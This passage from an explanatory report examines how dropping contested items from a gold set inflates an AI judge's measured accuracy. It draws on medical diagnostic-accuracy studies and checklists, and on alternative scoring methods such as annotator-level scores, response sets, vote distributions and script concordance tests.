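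No panel voted on these labels, so chance in panel membership can't explain the gains. Measurement error is still possible, since someone with a value of 22 might get 18 on a repeat test. But the Roche spike test matched about 94% of the borderline positive labels, which would be hard to explain if many were wrong. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from real difficulty in detecting weak immune responses.

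Einhauser and colleagues point out that the tests licensed earliest gained the most, and suggest that later developers had access to more varied blood samples. Four tests are too few to establish this, and removing a different range of values would have produced different gains.

### Average effects across many studies

To find out how much study design matters in general, researchers have compared studies of the same test that used different designs. They summarise each study with the diagnostic odds ratio:

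diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 9 = 36. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the average odds ratio of studies with a design flaw divided by that of studies without it. A value above 1 means that studies with the flaw report better results on average.

In 1999, a team led by Jeroen Lijmer examined 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that compared patients with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that used a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the odds ratio raises apparent accuracy by much less than a factor of three. If the inflation affected sensitivity and specificity equally, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% would appear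 to have about 87% and 94%.

A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses. Its ratio for studies with severe cases and healthy controls was even higher at 4.9, but only five studies had this design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The inflation was large for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

Consensus filtering is a milder form of selection, because the remaining items come from the same collection as those removed. The closest feature in the 2006 analysis is probably the failure to enrol eligible patients in the order they arrive, which lets researchers leave out complicated cases. Its ratio was 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1), which in the example would raise apparent sensitivity from 80% to 83% and specificity from 90% to 92%.

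Some individual comparisons look much worse. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study in which emergency clinicians used ultrasound to find blood clots in the leg. It enrolled consecutive patients and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enrol consecutive patients reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 91.8%. The clinicians and equipment may also have differed, so patient selection may not explain the whole gap.

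Selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 analysis, the ratio was 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) for studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than by their symptoms. This is possibly because doctors treat obvious cases without further testing and never test people who are unlikely to be ill, which leaves the doubtful cases. A ratio of 0.5 would lower the example's sensitivity to about 74% and its specificity to 86%. For the same reason, a gold set of escalated items could make an evaluator look less accurate than it is on routine work.

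Neither analysis isolates the effect of removing borderline cases. The 2006 team wanted to study the effect of uninterpretable results, but fewer than half of the studies reported them. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a chapter of a handbook for reviewers of medical tests, note that only a few such comparisons exist. For many design features, the evidence consists of case studies or theoretical reasoning.

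Some direct evidence comes from CT scans of the heart's arteries, where calcium deposits can make a segment unreadable. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that tried several ways of handling these segments. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above one without it. Counting unreadable results as errors gave an AUC of 0.93. The other approaches, which included dropping the segments or the patients, gave AUCs between 0.96 and 0.99.

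### Police officers tested on suspects already judged impaired

In the United States, police officers trained as "drug recognition experts" examine suspects and judge whether drugs have impaired their driving. This resembles an evaluator's work more than an antibody test does, because the result depends on a person's judgment. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviewed the three studies most often cited in American criminal trials as evidence that these officers are accurate.

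In the Compton study, drivers had to pass several filters before an expert examined them. An ordinary officer had to judge a driver impaired and make an arrest. Officers then did a quick examination and excluded anyone who didn't appear impaired by drugs or who refused a blood test. The experts concluded that all 173 remaining suspects had taken drugs. Blood tests confirmed this for 162 of them, so the study reported that the experts were right 94% of the time.

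Kane points out that accusing suspects by coin toss would have done equally well. On average, 86.5 suspects would have been accused, and 81 of them would have had drugs in their blood, also 94%. The 94% measures how common drugs were among the selected suspects. The same thing can happen in a gold set if the filter leaves mostly one answer, as it did for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays.

In the 94% figure, a prediction also counts as correct if the blood test found any drug other than alcohol, even if the expert named a different one. Accuracy varied widely by drug, with a sensitivity of 91% for PCP and 19% for cocaine. Kane considers such figures upper limits.

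The Adler study also examined people whom officers had already arrested. It reported that laboratory analysis supported 83.5% of the experts' decisions, but that figure leaves out wrong predictions for any suspect with at least one right prediction. The experts predicted the laboratory findings correctly for only 43% of the suspects. They may also have relied on more than their examinations, since 434 suspects confessed to taking drugs.

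The Bigelow study gave known doses to healthy young men in a laboratory, so it could test directly whether clearer cases were easier to identify. For every drug given at more than one dose, the experts were better at spotting the men who received the higher dose. The accuracies the study highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

This doesn't prove that the experts were bad at their job. Compton and Adler generally took blood or urine only after an expert had judged a suspect impaired, so nobody can calculate how often the experts would have wrongly accused a sober driver. Kane also assessed the studies alone, whereas Reitsma and colleagues recommend at least two independent assessors. But the coin-toss result depends only on arithmetic, and it means the study's headline figure is not evidence of the experts' skill.

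### Cases where the selection mattered little

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled studies of a test that detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. Four of the nine studies in their main analysis had overt control groups, so they repeated the analysis without them:

| Studies included | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
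|---|---|---|
| All nine | 77% (66–86%) | 100% (99–100%) |
| Five without overt control groups | 80% (59–92%) | 99% (96–100%) |

Sensitivity was slightly higher without the suspect studies, the opposite of what spectrum bias would predict. Ye and colleagues conclude that these designs did not materially change the result. This is plausible for a test that looks for bacterial DNA. Such a test rarely gives a false positive even in people with another spinal disease, so its specificity is already close to 100% and healthy controls can hardly raise it.

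However, the evidence is too limited to rule out a substantial effect. The diagnostic odds ratio was 213 for all nine studies and 280 for the remaining five, but the interval for the five runs from 69 to 1,130. Even a threefold fall from 213, to 71, would be just inside that interval.

The standard for confirming a diagnosis made a much larger difference. In the main analysis, a diagnosis of tuberculosis could rest on several kinds of evidence, such as tissue examination, scans and response to treatment. In six studies that accepted only a laboratory culture of the bacteria, sensitivity was 94% and specificity 62%. Cultures often miss spinal tuberculosis because the samples contain few bacteria, and any missed case that the DNA test detected counted as a false positive. The cases that grew in culture probably contained more bacteria and were easier to detect. A strict standard can therefore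 leave only the clear cases among the positives and mislabel the difficult ones as negatives.

*Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of a blood test for sepsis, also reported little effect. It found an AUC of 0.90 in studies whose controls included healthy people and 0.85 in studies whose controls were all ill with similar symptoms, and described these results as similar without testing the difference. But these AUCs mean that the test ranked a control above a patient with sepsis in 10% of pairs with the easier controls and 15% with the harder ones, which is 50% more errors.

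### What the medical checklists require

Medicine has two kinds of checklist for this problem. QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) helps reviewers judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) lists what researchers should disclose. Kane used the original version of QUADAS. Its first question is whether the people tested were representative of those who will take the test in practice, and none of the three drug-recognition studies met that criterion.

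The next version, QUADAS-2, includes the question "Did the study avoid inappropriate exclusions?" (*QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*). Reitsma and colleagues give the example of a study of CT scans for blood clots in the lung that excludes people with existing lung disease. Doctors will use the scan on these patients, who may be harder to diagnose. A "no" signals possible bias, and reviewers then decide whether the exclusion is serious enough to put the study at high risk of bias.

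That question covers only exclusions at enrolment. People removed later fall under a separate QUADAS-2 heading, "flow and timing". Consensus filtering would belong there, because the builder drops an item only after the panel has labelled it. A reviewer who checked only how the builder collected the items could miss the filter.

QUADAS-2 also separates bias from applicability. A study can measure a test's accuracy correctly for one group of patients and still be a poor guide to its accuracy for another. Likewise, the invented judge's 90% could be correct for the items in its test set but a poor guide to its accuracy on other items.

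The current version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the abstract of *Quadas-3* (2026), reviewers now start by describing an ideal trial for their question and judge each accuracy estimate separately, instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. A study that published scores with and without its borderline cases could therefore receive a different judgment for each. The tool's official page, hosted by the University of Bristol, lists its four areas as participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. Analysis replaces "flow and timing", so reviewers would presumably now consider a consensus filter there.

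Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a version of STARD for medical AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 40 items, including 14 new ones and four revised for AI, according to the copy in *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* would reveal a consensus filter. Researchers must list their exclusion criteria for both participants and data in the order applied, and explain how they handled indeterminate results, including those of the reference standard, such as a split panel. They must also report how severe the disease was among those who had it, and whether the data match the population in which the AI will be used.

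STARD-AI permits any exclusion provided the team reports it, so a team could drop every image on which its radiologists disagreed and still comply. Readers would then know how much of the collection was missing, which builders of gold sets for AI judges don't always disclose.

### What carries over to written work

The arithmetic of spectrum bias applies fully to AI judges. A judge will seem better at catching unacceptable answers if the filter has removed those with subtle faults, and better at passing acceptable answers if it has removed good ones that look suspicious. A single accuracy figure can hide which has happened, so a builder should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

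The medical ratios carry over less well, because they depend on how many borderline cases the researchers left out and how hard those cases were for the test being studied. The antibody tests' gains of 2 to 11 points happen to be close to the inflation found for many AI systems when they were rescored by level of agreement.

The larger difference is that an antibody test is wrong if it comes back negative for someone whose blood neutralizes the virus, however weak the immune response, whereas an AI judge's miss on a matter of opinion, such as bluntness, may be reasonable disagreement. The judge's lower score on borderline answers therefore combines mistakes with disagreement, and the medical studies can't show how much of the drop is due to each.

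Medicine has questions of this kind too. The cutoff of 20 for neutralizing antibodies is a convention, as are the boundaries of atypia. The drug-recognition studies had no measure of impairment, since a drug can remain in the blood after its effects have worn off. The chest X-ray and dermatology studies relied on panels of doctors, so they are a closer comparison for AI judges than the antibody studies are.

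Some written work, however, can be checked against facts. Tests can show whether a program runs correctly, and a reference database can settle whether two drugs interact. In such cases, a builder could copy the antibody study's design by keeping the items on which experts disagree, taking the accepted answers from the independent check, and scoring the evaluator with and without the disputed items. Medical researchers sometimes use later events as the check, such as whether the patients they follow become ill. A platform could not use the outcome of an appeal this way, because it is only another person's opinion of the same post.

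## Scoring methods that keep contested items

Judgments about tone, helpfulness or policy rarely have an independent check that could settle contested items. Reporting accuracy by level of agreement keeps those items but still scores the evaluator against the majority label, and the weighted score of He and colleagues gives the most divided items no weight. Other methods change what counts as a good answer by comparing the evaluator with each rater separately, accepting every answer that raters find reasonable, or using the distribution of the panel's votes.

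### Comparing verdicts with individual opinions

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that classifiers for toxic comments did well in tests but badly with users because the tests pooled many opinions into one label. They instead compare a classifier's output with each annotator's opinion, after removing labels that differ from the annotator's primary label. A person's primary label is the one they would give most often if asked about the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers.

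The method has four steps:

1. Find out how often people contradict themselves. Many datasets ask annotators some questions twice to check their attention. If f is the chance that a label differs from the person's primary label, a person's two answers to a yes/no question differ when exactly one of them is such a flip. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
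2. Correct the votes. If a share p of annotators chose an answer, the share for whom it is the primary label is (p − f) / (1 − 2f), with negative values set to zero.
3. Draw at least ten labels for each item from the corrected shares.
4. Score the classifier against all of those labels, using any ordinary measure.

Suppose six annotators call a comment toxic and four do not. Annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments this divided, so f is about 0.176. The corrected share for "toxic" is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65%, which leaves 35% for "not toxic". (Gordon and colleagues report 54% and 28% because they discard the remaining 18% as noise, but the ratio between the two labels is the same apart from rounding.) A classifier that calls the comment toxic gets 0.65 of a point.

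In a test with six unanimous comments and four on which 65% of annotators chose the majority label, a classifier that always gave the majority label would score (6 + 4 × 0.65) / 10, or 86%. Against majority labels it would score 100%, with or without a consensus filter.

Gordon and colleagues ran that perfect majority predictor on five datasets. "Raw votes" in this table means the score against individual labels before any correction for noise:

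| Task | Measure | Majority label | Raw votes | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | accuracy | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | accuracy | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | accuracy | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in context | accuracy | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC, the AUC used earlier for heart scans, is here the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above one that isn't toxic. The best published model for toxic comments scored 0.95 against majority labels, which seemed almost perfect. Gordon and colleagues also tested a real model with a popular design, and its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

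The predictor's recall on toxic comments was 0.494. About half of the stable "toxic" opinions therefore concerned comments that most annotators did not call toxic. The scores changed much less for photographs and word meanings, but the 9-point drop for photographs is not trivial, and Gordon and colleagues had no repeated labels for that dataset.

They describe the predictor's results as the highest that any classifier could achieve. That is true for accuracy, since no single yes/no verdict can match more people's judgments than the majority answer does. It isn't necessarily true for ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. The predictor treats a comment that 55% of people find toxic the same as one that everyone finds toxic. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could exceed 0.734.

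#### How this differs from filtering

These drops measure the effect of reducing several opinions to one label. None of them comes from a consensus filter, because the test sets kept their contested items. The earlier example, in which every question splits the population 70–30, separates the two effects. An evaluator that always gives the population's majority answer scores 92.7% on the questions where a three-person panel is unanimous, 78.4% on all questions against the panel's majority label, and 70% against individual panel members. Filtering therefore adds 14.3 points to the score, and reducing the opinions to one label adds 8.4.

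Both effects occur only when people disagree. Gordon and colleagues object to filtering for much the same reason that they object to majority labels. They argue that filtering hides beliefs that users still hold and removes difficult examples that will appear when the classifier is in use.

#### How good the noise estimate is

The correction depends heavily on f. When a dataset has no repeated questions, Gordon and colleagues estimate f with a technique from recommender systems that predicts each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators. They count its errors as flips. On toxic comments, where they could also estimate f from repeated questions, this technique raised the mean estimate of f from 0.122 to 0.163 and the predictor's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. The figures for credibility, photographs and word meanings all rely on this more generous estimate.

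They also checked the correction on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, which showed each annotator's usual answer directly. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy scored against those usual answers, and 36% of the same gap for ROC AUC.

Asking people the same question again can expose only the mistakes they don't repeat. A pharmacist who learned outdated advice will give the same wrong answer every time, and the method will treat it as a stable opinion. The method is also subject to any bias in who labelled the items. Gordon and colleagues warn that this bias may matter more here than with majority labels, since pooling can mask some differences between annotators and users.

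Finally, the method assumes that each person has one best answer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact checker who gives different answers on different days may find both acceptable, depending on which part of the article they focus on. The method still gives the evaluator no credit from that person for the less frequent answer.

### Accepting every reasonable answer

Guerdan and colleagues address that last problem by asking raters to select every option that could reasonably apply, instead of using the usual forced-choice format, in which a rater must pick one. They call the selection a response set. For the question "Is this reply toxic?", a rater can choose yes, no, or both.

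Suppose 20% of raters consider only "yes" reasonable, 50% only "no", and 30% both. If raters in the last group choose at random when forced to pick one, "yes" gets 20% + 15% = 35% of the votes and "no" gets 65%. If they all pick "yes" instead, the vote is 50–50, even though the raters' opinions of the reply are the same.

Response sets can't be calculated from forced-choice votes. A 35–65 vote could also come from raters who each find only one answer reasonable, or from a group in which 70% accept both answers and 30% accept only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task has one option for every possible response set. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same votes, and collecting more votes doesn't help.

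A yes/no question needs just one more option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible combinations of reasonable answers, so adding an option for each would be impractical. For such tasks, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable.

#### A worked score

One scoring method calculates, for each option, the share of raters whose response set includes it. In the example, 50% include "yes" and 80% include "no". The method calculates the same shares for an AI judge by asking it the question repeatedly, then adds up the squared differences between the judge's shares and the raters'. A lower score is better.

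Judge A includes "yes" in 60% of its answers and "no" in 80%, so its score is (0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Judge B always includes "no" and never includes "yes", so its score is (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.29. Judge A's lower score means it is much closer to the raters.

The usual method can reverse this ranking. The raters' majority label is "no", so the method marks Judge B right. If Judge A accepts both answers 40% of the time and always picks "yes" in those cases, its forced choice is "yes" 60% of the time, and the method marks it wrong.

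Suppose a company blocks any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. It would block this reply if it relied on the raters' answers or Judge A's, but not if it relied on Judge B's. Under forced choice, the habits of raters and judges determine how doubtful replies are treated. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the company should decide this instead, since a moderation team and a team measuring how often a chatbot is toxic may want to treat such replies differently.

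#### Results on 11 tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. They compared the judge that ranked first on each agreement measure with the judge that did best at a practical job, either making the same blocking decisions as people or estimating how common a property is.

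The judges handled doubt very differently. When they rated fluency and had to choose one option, the judges that picked the negative one would also have accepted the positive one in about 10% to 53% of those cases, depending on the judge. On toxicity, forced-choice scoring ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight judges. Scoring by response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

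That was the most severe case. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the same judge scored best on Cohen's kappa and on the practical measure. But on fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one vote-based measure, and choosing it increased the error in the estimated share of fluent texts by 28 percentage points.

The main weakness of these results is that the human response sets were simulated. The original datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed that some fraction β of the raters who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied β over the range they had measured in the AI judges and applied the same value to every item in a task.

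The "true" answer can depend on this assumption. If 35% of raters call a reply toxic and β is 0.2, the share who could accept "toxic" is 35% + 0.2 × 65% = 48%, and the company above lets the reply through. If β is 0.3, the share is 54.5%, and the company blocks it. The experiments are good evidence that forced choice can select the wrong judge, but they aren't good evidence of how often this happens with real raters.

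Measuring β may not cost much. In a simulation, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to select judges almost as well as a complete collection of response sets. But selecting several answers takes more thought, so each of these ratings may cost more.

Response sets also suit ambiguous instructions better than missing knowledge. If a reply is toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another, both answers are defensible. But if pharmacists accept both "interact" and "do not interact" for a pair of drugs, they are only reporting that they don't know which is true, and an evaluator that gives the wrong answer would still get credit.

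### Matching the distribution of votes

Instead of asking raters for more than one answer, a builder can treat the split itself as the target. The evaluator states a probability for each answer, and its score depends on how close those probabilities are to the panel's shares. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, use the total variation distance:

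distance = ½ × Σ |evaluator's probability − panel's share|

Suppose 100 people vote 60, 30 and 10 on three answers. An evaluator that gives those answers probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% has a distance from the vote shares of ½ × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15. An evaluator that gives the most popular answer 100% has a distance of ½ × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40. Both would count as correct against the majority label.

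Majority labels can even make the better evaluator look worse. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is commonly measured against the majority label. Baan and colleagues measured it this way on ChaosNLI, where each question has 100 votes. A hypothetical model that reproduced the votes exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a real model. The hypothetical model's top answer always matched the majority label, but its confidence was only as high as the share of votes for that label, so it was scored as underconfident.

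A popular adjustment to RoBERTa's probabilities cut its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but only reduced the average distance between its probabilities and people's votes from 0.26 to 0.22. As a benchmark for a good result, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each question and treated them as a model's prediction. RoBERTa made large errors far more often than these samples did, with or without the adjustment.

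Accuracy can also get worse while distance improves. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on ChaosNLI before and after long reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. On the MNLI questions, four of the seven became less accurate after reasoning but moved closer to the human votes. Qwen's accuracy, for instance, fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its divergence improved from 0.093 to 0.080.

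They also gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On MNLI, the reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in final accuracy, but the choice of model reading it explained 83% of the variation in divergence. A company that improves an AI judge's reasoning and checks only its accuracy could therefore miss how well the judge represents doubt.

#### Objections to using votes as the target

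Gordon and colleagues object that a moderation system must either remove a post or keep it. A classifier that predicts a 60–40 split perfectly will still make a decision that 40% of people reject, and its perfect score won't reflect that. The objection has less force for an evaluator that decides which cases to pass to a person, because that decision depends on an accurate estimate of disagreement.

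Guerdan and colleagues object that the votes come from forced choices, so different response sets can produce the same split. In their experiments, though, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human votes to the judge's probabilities worked almost as well as response sets while β stayed below about 0.2 to 0.3. This measure is Σ h log(h / j), where h is the human share for an answer and j is the judge's probability, and it heavily penalizes a judge that almost rules out an answer many people chose. They recommend it when a builder has only forced choices. Swapping h and j gave worse selections.

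The method also needs many votes on every item. If a large population splits 60–40, the standard error of the observed share is about 5 percentage points with 100 voters, 11 with 20 and 28 with three. A panel of three pharmacists cannot produce a 60–40 split, so an evaluator that correctly predicted the population's split would be penalised on every item. The target also includes voters' random mistakes, and Baan and colleagues consider separating these from real disagreement an important challenge.

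### Examinations that give credit for minority answers

Medical educators faced this problem with human examinees long before AI judges existed. A script concordance test deliberately includes questions on which experienced doctors disagree. Its name comes from the theory that doctors store knowledge in "scripts" that link diseases, symptoms and treatments. *AMEE Guide 075e*, an introduction for educators, traces this theory to cognitive psychology.

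Each case describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. The examinee judges how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment. For example, a woman of 60 suddenly becomes short of breath, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that she took a ten-hour flight last week. The examinee rates whether this makes a clot much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), no more or less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

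The examiners give the same item to a panel of experts. The most popular answer earns one point, and every other answer earns its number of votes divided by the votes for the most popular one. With an invented panel of 15, the credit could be:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |

An examinee who answers +2 gets half a point. The panel members themselves average (8 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.375) / 15, or 74%, so an examinee who scores 74% on such items would match the average panel member. Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues therefore insist in *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* that raw scores are meaningful only when examiners also report the panel's mean and standard deviation.

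#### Whether divided questions separate good examinees from bad

The gap between the panel and a random guesser is wider on questions where the panel agrees. Someone who guesses among the five answers above averages 37.5%, about 37 points below the panel. If all 15 experts had chosen +1, a guesser would average 20% and the panel 100%, a gap of 80 points. But medical students do not guess at random, and if they already know the answers on which every doctor agrees, only the harder judgments can separate them from specialists. *Assessment of clinical reasoning in the context of uncertainty* (Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2006) used family medicine items to study how variation in the panel's answers relates to the test's power to discriminate.

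Scores on whole tests rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported averages of 51.6 for students, 71.2 for residents (doctors in specialist training) and 76.7 for specialists. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2019) reported averages of 64.9 for 105 students and 70.4 for 13 experienced general practitioners. These averages combine divided and nearly unanimous questions, so they don't show which kind accounts for the differences between groups.

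Lambert and colleagues also cut their test from 90 questions to 70 when they optimised it. Test developers can still drop items even when the format tolerates disagreement, and readers would need to know the rule for removing them to tell what kind of case the final test lacks.

#### Who sits on the panel

The credits depend on which experts vote. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 French students against panels of residents, less experienced physicians and experienced physicians. With 20 people on each panel, the median score was 69.1 against the residents, 67.1 against the less experienced physicians and 65.4 against the experienced ones. With ten on each panel, the medians varied more, from 68.4 to 62.5.

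The students apparently reasoned more like doctors who had recently been students. If the builder of an AI judge recruited junior raters, the judge could similarly gain a few points without judging any better.

Experience does not guarantee a correct standard either. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* describes a study that compared the answers of emergency medicine consultants with published likelihood ratios, which measure how much a finding changes the odds of a disease. The comparison raised doubts about whether the panel's judgment was valid enough to serve as the standard. Where such ratios exist, the question has a factual answer, which is a better standard than the panel's votes.

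#### Examinees who hedge

The most damaging criticism is that the scoring rule rewards examinees for avoiding the ends of the scale. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed examinees' answers and found that people could raise their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who chose the midpoint for every item would have beaten most of the examinees who used the scale as intended.

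In the flight example, 12 of the 15 experts thought that the flight made a clot more likely, yet an examinee who answers "neither" gets 0.375 of a point. The same answer gets full credit on items where most experts think that the new fact is irrelevant. Over a whole test, an examinee can therefore get a respectable score by always answering "neither". Lineberry and colleagues conclude that scoring by panel votes "cannot be recommended". A small study of 16 fellows and 10 residents, also described in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, found the test vulnerable to examinees who deliberately avoid extreme answers.

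The test's defenders have some evidence that ordinary examinees are not gaming it. When researchers asked medical students to write down their reasons, more than 99% of the answers that earned full or partial credit had reasoning that matched the experts', and 99% of the answers that earned nothing rested on faulty reasoning. This supports the scores of students who answer sincerely, but it can't rule out gaming by those who know how. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2014) argued in *Script concordance tests*, part of a later exchange of letters, that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence.

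Some critics reject partial credit. *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods applied to the script concordance* (2005) starts from the position that medical assessment requires a single best answer and compares two scoring methods based on panel votes with three that accept only one answer.

#### Language models take the test

In 2025, the neurology resident Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 script concordance questions from ten collections to ten language models and compared their scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. According to a summary, PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several collections but scored below senior residents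 and attending physicians.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of errors is more useful. Models tuned for reasoning chose extreme answers too often, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

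The criticism by Lineberry and colleagues suggests another explanation for part of the gap. If the scoring rule favours people who avoid −2 and +2, a model that uses those answers freely will lose points even when it gets the direction right. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, described it as surprising that the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, since o1-preview usually scores higher on other medical tests. o1-preview could have scored lower because it chose extreme answers more readily, even if the two models' medical judgment was equally good.

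Answering style probably isn't the full explanation. A model that labels an irrelevant fact as relevant is wrong about whether the fact has an effect, not just how strong the effect is, and o3, which is also a reasoning model, did best. Researchers could separate the explanations by scoring only the direction of each answer, or by adding an imaginary examinee that always answers "neither". If that examinee outscored most of the models, the test would be measuring caution at least as much as reasoning.

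*ER-Reason* (2025), a test of clinical reasoning built from emergency room records, borrows the question format but not the scoring method. Two physicians annotated each step and a third settled their disagreements, so the accepted answer is a single consensus score. Contested questions stay in the test, but the overruled physician's answer earns no credit.

### What each method needs and what it misses

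The methods make different demands on a panel, and each leaves some errors undetected:

| Method | What the panel must supply | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual opinions | several labels per item, and repeat labels on some items | mistakes that a rater makes every time |
| Response sets | all reasonable answers, on at least 100 items or so | wrong answers that raters find plausible |
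| Distribution of votes | dozens of votes per item | bad final decisions by an evaluator that predicts the split well |
| Script concordance | about 10 to 20 experts on every item | evaluators that hedge |

These demands are hardest to meet where experts are expensive. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance* notes that even an ordinary script concordance test requires several specialists to answer varied questions carefully and consistently. A gold set of 1,000 items with 20 votes each would need 20,000 expert judgments. Repeat labels are cheaper because each expert can redo just a small sample, but many expert datasets, including HealthBench, lack them.

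With a small panel, these methods may keep the contested items but learn little from them. The company with three pharmacists could already calculate these scores from its 100 answers:

| Scoring rule | AI judge | Evaluator that always gives the majority label | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label, agreed answers only | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Majority label, all answers | 81% | 100% | 50% |
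| Match with individual pharmacists | 79% | 90% | 50% |
| Credit in proportion to votes | 87% | 100% | 57.5% |

The third row has no correction for noise because nobody marked an answer twice. In the last row, the judge earns half a point for matching the dissenting pharmacist, so on the 30 contested answers it gets 18 points for matching the majority and 6 for matching the dissenter. That total of 24 is 80%, while a guesser would get 75%. On the same answers, the judge beats the guesser by 10 percentage points when scored against the majority label, but by only 3 when scored against individual pharmacists. A larger panel would help, because a 12–3 vote gives the minority answer only a quarter of a point, while a two-to-one vote always gives it half.

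The company cannot calculate a response-set score because each pharmacist gave only one mark. It would have to ask the pharmacists whether the other mark was also reasonable. If the dissenters mostly said yes, the judge's 12 misses on contested answers would look far less serious than if they said their colleagues had overlooked a dangerous dose.

No scoring rule in either table can detect a mistake that the whole panel shares, such as outdated advice that all three pharmacists learned, because the panel then has no disagreement to preserve.
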